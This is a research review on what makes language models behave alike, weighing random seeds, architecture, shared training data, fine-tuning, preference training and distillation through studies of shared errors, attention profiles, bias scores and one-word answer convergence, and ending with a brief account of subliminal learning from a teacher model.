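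Such a correlation can miss substantial differences between models. Michaelov and colleagues found nearly identical patterns across the *PolyPythias* seeds, yet the same models had a kappa of only about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions. Most of the variation in word probabilities is between common, predictable words and rare, surprising ones, and almost any trained model can tell those apart. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question can depend on small differences in probability between a few plausible options. Architecture could therefore have a larger effect on shared mistakes than on word probabilities.

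The Mamba and RWKV models were also small and trained only briefly. Differences in reasoning between architectures, such as those Allen-Zhu reported on artificial tasks, might not show up in models this small.

### Which words models attend to

Differences between seeds can also serve as a baseline for comparing what happens inside models. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) studied attention in transformers in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head gives more weight to some tokens than to others. For every document, they added up the attention each token received across all the heads, counting a head more when it passed on more information from that token. They removed the effect of a token's position and measured the rank correlation between different models' totals for the same document.

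The study covered 67 released models and 850 documents, along with the *PolyPythias* runs. Maiorca and colleagues sorted many of the pairs by what the models had in common:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Average correlation | Middle 90% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-tuned version | 12 | 0.97 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Same family, different size | 22 | 0.89 | 0.81–0.95 |
| Same recipe, different seed | 225 | 0.82 | 0.63–0.93 |
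| Same architecture, different lab | 28 | 0.79 | 0.69–0.90 |
| Different lab, data and tokenizer | 85 | 0.76 | 0.55–0.87 |

Models that differ only in seed have a similarity of 0.82, and models from different labs that share an architecture have a similarity of 0.79. Maiorca and colleagues warn against comparing these levels directly, because they scored the seed pairs on longer stretches of text, with a median of 5,676 characters instead of about 4,785. The small gap therefore may not mean that changing the seed matters almost as much as changing labs.

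Model size is probably a bigger problem. The 225 seed pairs consist of 45 pairs at each of five sizes, and the smallest models have only 14 million parameters. When Maiorca and colleagues compared each run with the average of the other nine runs of its size, the correlation was 0.78 for the 14-million-parameter models and 0.94 for the 410-million-parameter ones. The small models lower the average for seed pairs, which helps explain why models of different sizes agree more than models that differ only in their seed. Pairs of 410-million-parameter runs had a correlation of 0.90, which is a fairer comparison for the released models because nearly all of them are at least that large.

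By this measure, the correlation is 0.11 lower for two models from different labs with the same architecture than for two runs of one recipe. It is only another 0.03 lower for pairs that differ in lab, data and tokenizer. Architecture can't explain the 0.11 drop, because the models in each of those pairs share an architecture. The 0.03 drop is smaller than the standard deviation within either group (0.06 and 0.09), and it may come from the data or the tokenizer.

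None of these groups controls for capability, which clearly affects this measure. Maiorca and colleagues followed one Pythia model through training and compared its profile with the average profile of four trained models from other families. The correlation was near zero at the start and 0.84 at the end. It began to rise only once the model predicted text better than a simple table of word pairs.

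Models without attention provide a more direct test of architecture. Maiorca and colleagues measured how strongly each input token influences the predictions of such models. The influence profiles of four Mamba models correlated at 0.42 to 0.47 with the average attention profile of the transformers. The one transformer measured the same way reached 0.50, which may be slightly high because its own attention was part of that average. Whether a model has an attention mechanism seems to make very little difference to which words influence its predictions.

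Architecture appears to matter much more on a second measure from the same study, which compares how models divide their attention between heads at different depths rather than which words receive it. On this measure, models from different families had a correlation of 0.82 if they shared an architecture and 0.37 if they didn't. Two models can therefore divide attention differently between heads and still attend to the same words. As with CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap, the apparent effect of architecture depends on which part of a model's internal workings researchers measure.

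Neither measure counts shared mistakes. Maiorca and colleagues proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, two models with very similar predictions must have similar influence profiles. The theorem doesn't establish the converse, so models that rely on the same words may still give different answers.

### Is the effect of architecture larger than that of the seed?

The studies differ in how well they can answer this:

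| Study | Did the researchers assign the architecture? | Did they hold capability fixed? | Comparison with seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | No | Partly, for the outside models | None |
| Michaelov and colleagues | Yes | No, but training was equal | Correlation of at least 0.93 for both |
| Maiorca and colleagues | No | No | Seed pairs are closer than pairs from different labs, even with the same architecture |

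The evidence on seeds is stronger than the evidence on architecture. *PolyPythias* and Madaan and colleagues changed only the seed between runs, so the seed caused the differences they found. The runs also ended with similar accuracy, so these comparisons come close to holding capability fixed without any adjustment.

Only Michaelov and colleagues' experiment supports a causal claim about how architecture affects the similarity of language models, and its measure is too coarse to show whether architecture matters more than the seed. The best evidence that it does comes from image classifiers. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that, among classifiers of similar accuracy, changing the architecture made two models' errors differ more than retraining did. However, they had only one retrained copy, and they often changed the training settings along with the architecture.

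I think architecture probably has a larger effect than the seed on mistakes in language models as well, because two models with different architectures also start from different random parameters. How much it adds is unknown. In the small *PolyPythias* models, two runs of one recipe can disagree on more than a third of four-option questions. If other language models vary as much, researchers who train only one run per architecture could easily mistake variation between seeds for an effect of architecture.

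## How much do shared data and shared tasks matter?

Language models get much of their training text from the web, and nearly all are first trained on the same task, predicting the next token. Either the shared data or the shared task could make models similar even when their architectures differ. Researchers have tested both in controlled experiments, mostly on small models. Other studies make it possible to compare the effect of changing the data recipe with that of changing only the random seed.

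### Training sets that overlap

Li and colleagues used the controlled-overlap design. They kept the task and the architecture the same and varied the fraction of training examples that two models shared, from 0 to 1. For example, if each model trains on 1,000 images, an overlap of 0.4 means that the two training sets have 400 images in common. At an overlap of 1, the sets are identical, so only the randomness of training can make the models differ.

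The image experiments used ten seeds and the text experiments used six. In general, the more examples two models shared, the more similar their activations were. There were exceptions on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 categories, so sharing more examples doesn't reliably raise similarity, even among ordinary image classifiers.

In *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, the same team (Vu, Li and colleagues) later extended the work to models ranging from small classifiers to large language models. They found clear evidence in both image and text classifiers, but weaker trends when language models generated text, which is the closest of these tasks to what a chatbot does.

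### The same images with different labels

Li and colleagues used a dataset called ColorShapeDigit800K to vary the task while keeping the data the same. Its images differ in colour, shape and digit, so the same image can have several correct labels. If one model learns to name the colour and another the digit, their tasks don't overlap. A third model that learns to name both shares part of its task with each of them.

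Models whose tasks overlapped more tended to have more similar activations. Li and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between overlap and similarity, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Their three estimates were 0.360, 0.566 and 0.747. Mutual information is zero only when two quantities are unrelated, but it doesn't show whether similarity rises or falls with overlap, and it isn't measured in units of similarity. These figures therefore don't measure how much more alike two models would become if their developers chose the same task.

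One motive for this experiment was the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge as they learn to do more tasks. Sharing tasks is slightly different from learning many, since two models that each learn only the same single task have all their tasks in common but aren't very capable. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence that tasks shape activations than that general competence makes models converge.

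### Did capability change as well?

Model performance probably didn't change much in the overlap experiment, because changing the overlap alters neither the size nor the source of the training sets. Some random samples can still happen to produce better models than others. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained language models on three random samples of FineWeb-Edu with the same training seed. The average benchmark score was about 59 for the 1.34B models, with a standard deviation of 0.26 points, and about 63 for the 3.33B models, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points. Differences this small would add noise to an overlap experiment, but there is no reason to expect them to grow or shrink as the overlap changes.

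The task experiment is harder to interpret, because models that learn different tasks don't have a common accuracy score. A model that is 95% accurate at naming colours and one that is 95% accurate at naming digits are not equally capable in any useful sense, since the first may have learned to ignore the digit. Matching their scores wouldn't hold capability fixed, because changing the task changes what the models can do. The result is best read as the total effect of the task, including any change in capability.

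### From similar activations to shared mistakes

Similar activations have some connection with similar mistakes, at least among image classifiers, so both experiments may be useful evidence about correlated failure. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) counted the features each pair of models shared and measured how often the two made the same mistake, relative to their average number of mistakes. The lowest rate of shared mistakes rose almost steadily with the number of shared features, but pairs with few shared features varied much more, and some still shared many mistakes. High similarity was therefore a fairly good warning of shared mistakes, but low similarity was poor evidence that two models would fail independently.

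The connection between activations and behaviour also depends on the inputs. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) found that similarity of activations tracked the models' behaviour most closely on datasets covering a single domain, and less consistently on other datasets. Models with matching outputs can also have different activations. Braun (2025) shows that in simple linear networks, some of these activations reflect the structure of the task while others barely do. Sharing a task could therefore change models' activations without changing any of their answers.

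*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) transferred more easily between vision models with more similar activations. Because an attacker has to create these shared failures, the result doesn't show how often such models fail on the same ordinary images.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) measured outputs directly to test whether decision-makers who share training data are more likely to give the same people bad outcomes. On benchmarks designed to study fairness, sharing data reliably had this effect. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for demographic groups, so comparing only groups would have missed part of the harm.

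Sharing data seems to have a smaller effect on image classifiers. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) compared how often two models gave different answers with how often each was wrong. Models trained on different images typically disagreed 1 to 1.11 times as often as either one was wrong, while the ratio for models trained on the same images was 0.77 to 1.

These ratios put a lower limit on the overlap of errors. Whenever exactly one model is wrong, the two must disagree. If each has an error rate of $e$ and they disagree at a rate of $D$, the rate at which both are wrong is therefore at least

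$$e - \frac{D}{2}.$$

Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of the test images. If the two had trained on different images, they would both be wrong on at least 4.4% to 5% of the test images. If they had trained on the same images, that minimum would be 5% to 6.2%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 1%. Most of the minimum overlap exists even when the models share no training images, perhaps because some test images are hard for any such classifier.

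Sharing the training images also removes surprisingly little of the disagreement. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) offers an explanation. It proves that if the averaged predictions of many runs are well calibrated, two runs on the same data will disagree, on average, exactly as often as a single run is wrong. Randomness in training can produce that much disagreement on its own, which leaves little for different data to add.

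### Different corpora for small language models

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison of how data and seeds affect the similarity of language models. The researchers trained four small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia and books, changing only the seed. They trained three more on web pages, film subtitles and news. They used 67 grammar tests to measure whether each model gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. They counted two models as similar if the same tests were easy or hard for both.

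Changing the corpus lowered this similarity more than changing the seed did, but the effect shrank as training went on. Differences in capability may explain some of the effect. In a separate comparison between a small model and checkpoints of a larger one, the correlation peaked above 0.9 when the two had about the same average accuracy, and fell once the small model overtook the checkpoint. If models learn grammar faster from some corpora than from others, that difference in speed alone would make them look less alike when compared after the same number of steps.

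Training on the same text wasn't enough to make very different kinds of models similar. Choshen and colleagues also tested a model that predicts each word from counts of short word sequences, built from the same Wikipedia and book text. Even when its average accuracy matched a GPT-2 model's, the two did well on different tests.

### Twenty-five data recipes

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of models for studying data recipes. It contains 1,050 models, pretrained on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination of recipe and size. All three runs are complete at the largest size, but at smaller sizes the second and third runs stopped after a quarter of the planned compute.

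At the largest size, this gives 75 pairs of models that share a recipe and 2,700 that don't. Magnusson and colleagues wanted to predict which recipe would produce the best model, so they compared accuracies and did not measure how many mistakes the models shared. Recipes do affect capability, since their rankings at 150 million parameters correctly predicted about 80% of the comparisons at 1 billion, where guessing would get half. But for some recipes, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as two percentage points on most tasks, so a single run of each can easily put two recipes in the wrong order.

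Some changes of training data affect capability more than others. *ReScraper* (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models on two cleaned collections of web pages, with five seeds each. Their average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and the worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other. The 3.33-billion-parameter models in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* scored 62.91 when trained on a random sample of the DCLM corpus and 62.85 when trained on random samples of FineWeb-Edu. The second pair of corpora would be much better for studying similarity, because there is almost no difference in average score to adjust for.

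Chang and colleagues compared which prompts each of 150 small models refused. The average correlation between models was 0.984 for copies of the same pretraining run, 0.811 for separate runs of the same data recipe, and 0.779 for runs of different data recipes.

### Seeds and recipes in a study of bias

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied how seeds and recipes affect social bias. They used the ten 410-million-parameter models from *PolyPythias* to study seeds, and one 1-billion-parameter DataDecide model for each of the 25 recipes. Their two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, contain paired sentences, such as one saying that old people can't learn new tricks and another saying the same of young people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length.

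The standard deviations of these scores, in percentage points, were:

| Score | Ten seeds | 25 recipes |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| StereoSet, overall | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race or colour | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 5.91 | 3.93 |

Recipes seem to matter somewhat more than seeds overall, and about twice as much for gender. But the right-hand column also includes variation from seeds, because each recipe has only one run. If seeds had the same effect on the DataDecide models as on the Pythia ones, the recipes' own contribution to the spread in overall CrowS-Pairs scores would be $\sqrt{1.77^2 - 1.21^2}$, or about 1.3 points, close to the 1.21 points from seeds. That assumption can't hold for physical appearance, where it would make the recipes' variance negative. The two sets of models differ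 in size, training data and length of training. Physical appearance has only 72 sentence pairs, so a standard deviation of 5.91 points amounts to about four pairs.

Seed variation makes some apparent effects of data less convincing. For DataDecide models trained on different proportions of the Dolma and DCLM corpora, Yahia and colleagues report StereoSet scores of 60.97% with no DCLM text, 61.82% with a quarter, 61.40% with half, 63.49% with three quarters and 61.92% with DCLM alone. They describe this as a non-monotonic effect of mixing. But with a seed standard deviation of 0.84 points, the difference between two runs of the same recipe would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the 1.6-point drop from three quarters DCLM to DCLM alone could easily be chance.

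In the same study, keeping only the top 10% of documents ranked by a quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. The gap of 5.55 points is about 2.3 times the standard deviation we would expect from random seeds, so this result is harder to dismiss as chance. It is one comparison among many, but it suggests that a filter's effect depends on the text it filters.

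Yahia and colleagues also found that models trained on different recipes had broadly similar profiles, with strong stereotyping on some subjects and little on others. Their published averages for the Pythia seeds and the DataDecide recipes have a correlation of about 0.96 across the nine named types of bias in CrowS-Pairs. Much of this similarity comes from the wording of the test rather than from stereotypes found in all web text. The scores they report for a Pythia model before any training have a correlation of about 0.81 with the DataDecide averages. An untrained model gives every token nearly the same probability, so its preferences depend mainly on how the sentences split into tokens.

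Two models can get the same score while preferring the stereotype in different pairs. The spread of scores in this study can therefore show whether seeds and recipes change how biased a model is, but not whether two models agree on individual pairs.

### Why overlap can matter when the recipe adds little

Li and colleagues found that shared data usually made models more alike. Among the 150 models, however, a shared recipe raised the correlation by only about 0.03. These findings can both be right, partly because the first is about activations and the second is about refusals.

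The two comparisons also vary the data over different ranges. Suppose similarity rises in a straight line by 0.10 as overlap goes from 0 to 1. If two recipes already share 70% of their material, giving both models the same recipe would raise similarity by only 0.03. The DataDecide recipes have a lot in common. All 25 include text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ten contain all or part of the same filtered corpus, DCLM-Baseline. Many of the others differ only in a quality filter or in whether they leave out a source such as Reddit. Comparing these recipes is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if one developer trained mainly on web pages and another on something else. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues changed the dataset much more drastically in their matched image models, and errors differed far more, although other training choices changed too.

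Two models can also share a recipe without sharing many documents. Each of the largest DataDecide models trained on about 100 billion tokens, but the full Dolma 1.7 corpus has 2.3 trillion. If two runs each took a random sample of 100 billion tokens from it, only about 4% of the text in one would also be in the other. In the terms of Li and colleagues' experiment, their overlap would be close to 0 even though they had the same recipe. The effect of sharing examples is therefore separate from the effect of sharing a recipe, and neither puts a limit on the other.

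Individual examples may also affect an image classifier more than a language model, because image classifiers usually train on each image many times, while language models usually train on most documents only once. This would fit the weaker trends that Vu and colleagues found for text generation.

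## Do post-training and learning from other models make models more alike?

Most people only use post-trained models, not the base models that pretraining produces. Developers tend to use similar post-training methods and often train on text that other models wrote, so post-training could make models more alike even when their pretraining differed.

### How each method could pull models together

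Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the words in its example answers, so two models trained on the same answers, or on answers in the same style, should become more similar.

The most common method of preference training is direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the judges who choose between answers can be people or other models. If training reached its theoretical optimum, the model would give answer $y$ to request $x$ with probability

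$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before preference training, $r$ is a score for how much the judges like the answer, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to $\pi_0$. With $\beta=0.1$, a typical value, an answer that scores 0.2 higher than another becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely relative to it. Judges with similar tastes could therefore push different models towards the same answers. But $\pi_0$ is still in the formula, so an answer that the model almost never gave before will usually stay rare.

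Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a teacher is wrong on 10% of questions. Two students each copy its answer on a random 80% of questions and answer the rest independently, also with a 10% error rate. Each student is wrong on 10% of questions with or without a shared teacher, but sharing one raises the proportion of questions that both get wrong from 1% to about 6.8%.

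Much of the research on post-training measures how varied one model's answers are, which is different from how similar two models are. Less varied answers make two models more alike only if both models settle on the same answers. Suppose two models each describe time as a river in 50% of their answers, a thief in 30% and a thread in 20%. They choose the same image 38% of the time. If post-training leads both to choose the river 90% of the time and each of the other images 5% of the time, they agree about 82% of the time. If one model instead chooses the thief 90% of the time and the others 5% each, they agree about 9% of the time.

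### One-word answers from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) directly compared 105 models from more than 20 labs by asking each for one-word replies to 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree". Each model answered each prompt eight times. Parikh counted only exact matches, which avoids the dispute over how to score the similarity of longer texts.

The score for each answer is its surprisal, which is higher the less often other models give that answer:

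$$s(a) = -\log_2\frac{n(a)+1}{N+V}.$$

Here $n(a)$ is how many times the other models gave answer $a$, $N$ is the total number of their answers, and $V$ is the number of different answers. Suppose the other 104 models give 832 answers, of which 790 are "oak", and there are 20 different answers in all. A model that says "oak" scores 0.11 bits, and one that names a tree no other model chose scores 9.7 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, and each extra bit means its answers are typically half as likely to come from the other models.

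In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all replies. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When Parikh asked for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models that avoided the most common answer often agreed on the second choice. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

Word frequency alone doesn't explain these answers. If models had chosen among them in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12% of replies, but it averaged 63%. Models also agreed more than people did. In 18 of 20 categories with comparable human data, the top answer made up a larger share of replies among models than among people, averaging 69% compared with 36%. The people were mostly American undergraduates from around 2004, and their task was different because they listed several examples, of which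 Parikh used the first.

Scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Models that enthusiasts had tuned, often to give them a particular persona, averaged 2.50 bits and small open models averaged 2.33, compared with 1.54 for models from the large American labs and 1.59 for those from Chinese labs. Parikh describes the high scorers as lightly post-trained or persona-tuned and the low scorers as heavily post-trained.

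This is weak evidence that more post-training causes conformity. Parikh sorted the models by origin, not by a measured amount of post-training, and did not control for capability, although the heavily trained models also tend to be larger and newer. Random sampling can also produce high scores. When Parikh set the sampling temperature to zero to get each model's most probable answer, WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest of any model. Its most probable answers were the same as the other models', but it gave them less consistently under random sampling. However, the temperature setting had no effect on 47 of the 105 models because of how they were served.

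Two DeepSeek models allow a cleaner comparison because they descend from the same base model. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23, so training after the base model can also move a model away from the common answers. But this later training may also have changed the model's capability, and the gap between the two shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55 at temperature zero.

### Which stage moves a model towards the common answers?

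A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of post-training. Parikh gave the same prompts to the copies of three of these models and compared their answers with those of the 105 models. The table shows surprisal in bits and, in brackets, the share of answers that matched the most common one.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
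|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |

Supervised fine-tuning moved all three models towards the common answers more than any other step did. Afterwards, the two OLMo models moved slightly closer to those answers and Tülu moved slightly away.

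Part of what a model learns in fine-tuning is to answer the question. A base model may respond to "Name a tree" by continuing the text with another instruction, which counts as an unusual answer. Fine-tuning therefore changes the ability to follow instructions at the same time as similarity. To separate the two, Parikh looked at the probabilities that base models gave to about six of the most common answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer overall first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that percentage, but in OLMo 3.1 32B it raised the top answer's share of the probability among these answers from 44% to 58%.

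So fine-tuning seems mainly to make models give answers they already favoured. "Serendipity" may be an exception. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never chose it in 199 attempts at the prompt "Pick a word", but after fine-tuning it did so 14% of the time. Preference training then reduced the share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some examples contain the output of an imaginary random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. These examples may explain the increase, but nobody has tested this by retraining the model without them.

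### Does fine-tuning create the common answers or reveal them?

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this by changing the fine-tuning data. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 ordinary examples plus 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about the five topics they later tested or used the images that models usually choose for those topics. The tuned model still had clear favourites for four of the five.

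The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the image that was already the model's most common, that image made up 48–92% of its answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image made up only 1–12%. Adding food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, had no visible effect, and 48% of the model's metaphors about time still used a river.

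Fortier and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning needs much less data to strengthen an existing preference than to create a new one. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it, which is too strong, because their model did learn an implausible metaphor about time when its training data contained five to seven copies. The comparisons nearly hold capability fixed, since the versions with different added metaphors differ in only five of 985 training examples, but the researchers didn't match the models on any benchmark.

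They also got base models to behave more like tuned ones by changing only the prompt. When the prompt began with a phrase a helpful assistant might use, the models' favourite images were:

| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river (87%) | time machine (30%) | shadow (51%) | bridge (21%) | light (33%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | thief (85%) | blanket (31%) | shadow (30%) | bridge (56%) | candle (29%) |
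| Qwen3 8B | thief (76%) | ghost (16%) | shadow (37%) | bridge (43%) | lighthouse (34%) |

All three base models favour the same metaphor for doubt, and they also agree on one for language. For time, Llama strongly favours a river, while the other two strongly favour a thief. Strengthening these preferences would therefore make Llama more like the others on doubt and language but less like them on time. Post-training can also change which metaphor a model favours, so a base model's response to one prompt is an imperfect guide to its later preferences.

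Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar pattern when models chose numbers at random. They worded each of 15 tasks in 100 ways and tested every published training stage of OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The base models' choices depended heavily on the wording. After supervised fine-tuning, the wording hardly mattered, and the choices closely matched those the base model had made with one particular wording. Later stages mostly concentrated the choices on numbers the models already chose often.

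The match also held across model families. One of OLMo's base distributions resembled Tülu's distribution after fine-tuning, although Tülu comes from a different base model. Samanta and colleagues say that one base model can predict the other family's result, but they picked the closest of 100 distributions after seeing that result. The match therefore shows that the two base models had similar options available, but not that anyone could have predicted which one fine-tuning would select. The study also did not hold capability fixed, and its tasks have no right answer.

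### The case for preference training

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to preference training instead. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring words. The models were Zephyr, built from Mistral 7B by fine-tuning and then DPO, and Tülu 3, whose final stage combines preference training with reinforcement learning.

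| | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: questions with only one group | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr: average number of groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3: questions with only one group | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3: average number of groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu's conclusion is based on the first row, where DPO produced the larger increase. But an increase from 1.5% to 4.0% amounts to only five questions, and the average number of groups fell about equally at both stages. In Tülu 3, that average partly recovered after fine-tuning. Zephyr's average uncertainty about each next word supports the conclusion better, since it fell by about 10% during fine-tuning and by a further 26% during DPO.

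The studies also measure variety differently. Two answers that make the same point in different words are different by Liu's measure, but nearly identical by the text embeddings that Fortier and colleagues used. By this second measure, Tülu 3's answers were already highly similar after supervised fine-tuning and became only slightly more so later. But Fortier and colleagues left the base models out of that comparison, so it can't show how much of the similarity fine-tuning added.

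The stage that matters most also depends on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found this with versions of OLMo 3 7B. The Think version learned from reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mixture. Averaged over 15 tasks, the Think version's diversity in meaning was 62% below the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training removed another 4% of the base level. For the Instruct version, these figures were 38% and 23%. Both versions finished with similar diversity, 38% and 34% of the base model's.

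Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing fine-tuning examples from more than one or two models. This is sensible, but their experiment didn't isolate the effect of the number of teacher models. The two sets of examples also differed in content, and fine-tuning for the Instruct model began from the Think model instead of the base model.

They did separate out part of the effect of capability by measuring diversity again on six tasks with checkable answers, using only the correct answers. A model that stops giving wrong answers becomes less varied, but that loss is harmless. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, 83% of the loss of diversity remained, compared with 57–64% on mathematics and less than 10% on one of the programming benchmarks. Better accuracy therefore explains most of the narrowing on some tasks and little of it on others.

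They also compared two models with about 49% accuracy on an algebra benchmark, the Think model with its reasoning switched off and a model trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The second model's correct answers were twice as diverse. As with the matched image classifiers, though, one model was in the comparison only because of a handicap, since switching off reasoning had lowered the Think model's accuracy by 28%.

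Both studies are about variety within one model, so neither can show that a training stage makes different models agree. Parikh's comparison with the other 105 models is more relevant, and it suggests that supervised fine-tuning has this effect.

### Swapping the instruction data

If fine-tuning mostly draws out tendencies the base model already has, then changing the fine-tuning data should matter less than changing the base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models.

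The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one anchoring test, a model decides how much of a budget to allocate, either straight away or after being asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between its two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Two models count as similar if their lists of 32 scores are close.

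Itzhak and colleagues then grouped the models by base model and by instruction data, and compared how well each grouping fitted. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is near 1 if models are much closer to their own group than to the other and near 0 if the groups overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
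| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The base model clearly matters more than the instruction data here. But a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base. Grouping by instruction data also did significantly better than chance when the researchers compared answers scenario by scenario.

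The two bases differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, so the experiment can't show which of these is responsible. Each base also comes from a single pretraining run, and another run of the same recipe might have produced different biases. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and might have limited how much the instruction data could change a model. However, the same pattern appeared in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are much closer to each other in size and architecture.

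Itzhak and colleagues did not match the two base models on capability. They measured MMLU accuracy, but only to check that their fine-tuning worked. A difference in capability could affect the bias scores, because a model that can't follow the question may give the same answer with or without the misleading number, and so appear unbiased.

### Why both findings can be true

Fine-tuning can make all models' answers more alike even if the remaining differences come mostly from their base models. Suppose two different base models have a similarity of 0.30 before fine-tuning. Afterwards, their similarity is 0.60 if they were tuned on different instruction data and 0.62 if they were tuned on the same data. Two models tuned from the same base on different data have a similarity of 0.70. In this example, fine-tuning roughly doubles the similarity of the two base models, but among the tuned models,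 sharing a base adds 0.10 and sharing instruction data adds only 0.02.

Parikh's stage-by-stage scores show the rise from 0.30 to 0.60 because they include the base models, whereas a grouping of tuned models can't show it because every model in it has already had that rise. Instruction datasets may also be so similar that swapping one for another changes little, even though skipping fine-tuning would change a great deal.

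Fortier and colleagues' results suggest how this might happen. If fine-tuning strengthens a base model's existing tendencies, models will converge where their bases share a tendency, as with shadows for doubt. Where the bases differ, as with rivers and thieves, the difference can persist or grow. The outcome would then depend heavily on the base model, even though fine-tuning changed the answers.

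### What does a student take from its teacher?

Distillation should make a student model resemble its teacher, but it doesn't copy everything equally well. In *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, Rawal and Toneva (2023) swapped words for synonyms or scrambled the middle letters of words in ways that barely changed one model's output, then checked whether a second model's prediction also stayed the same.

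In a comparison of BERT with distilled versions of it, the models lost more of their shared invariance to typing errors than to synonyms. This doesn't measure shared mistakes, because typing errors can leave two models' answers unchanged even if the models disagree on every sentence. The comparison also doesn't control for capability, since distilled models are usually smaller and weaker than their teachers.

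To measure the effect on shared mistakes, a researcher could train students from one base model on the outputs of two equally accurate teachers, then compare pairs that share a teacher with pairs that don't. Released models don't allow such a controlled comparison. According to DeepSeek's documentation, which Parikh cites, V3-0324 learned partly from the outputs of the company's reasoning model. It gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2, whose training history also includes model-written reasoning, did so in only seven. Training on another model's text evidently doesn't determine how conventional the student will be.

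### Subliminal learning

A student model can also acquire a teacher's preference from data unrelated to that preference. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud's team told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on those numbers, which contained no reference to cats. Afterwards, the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

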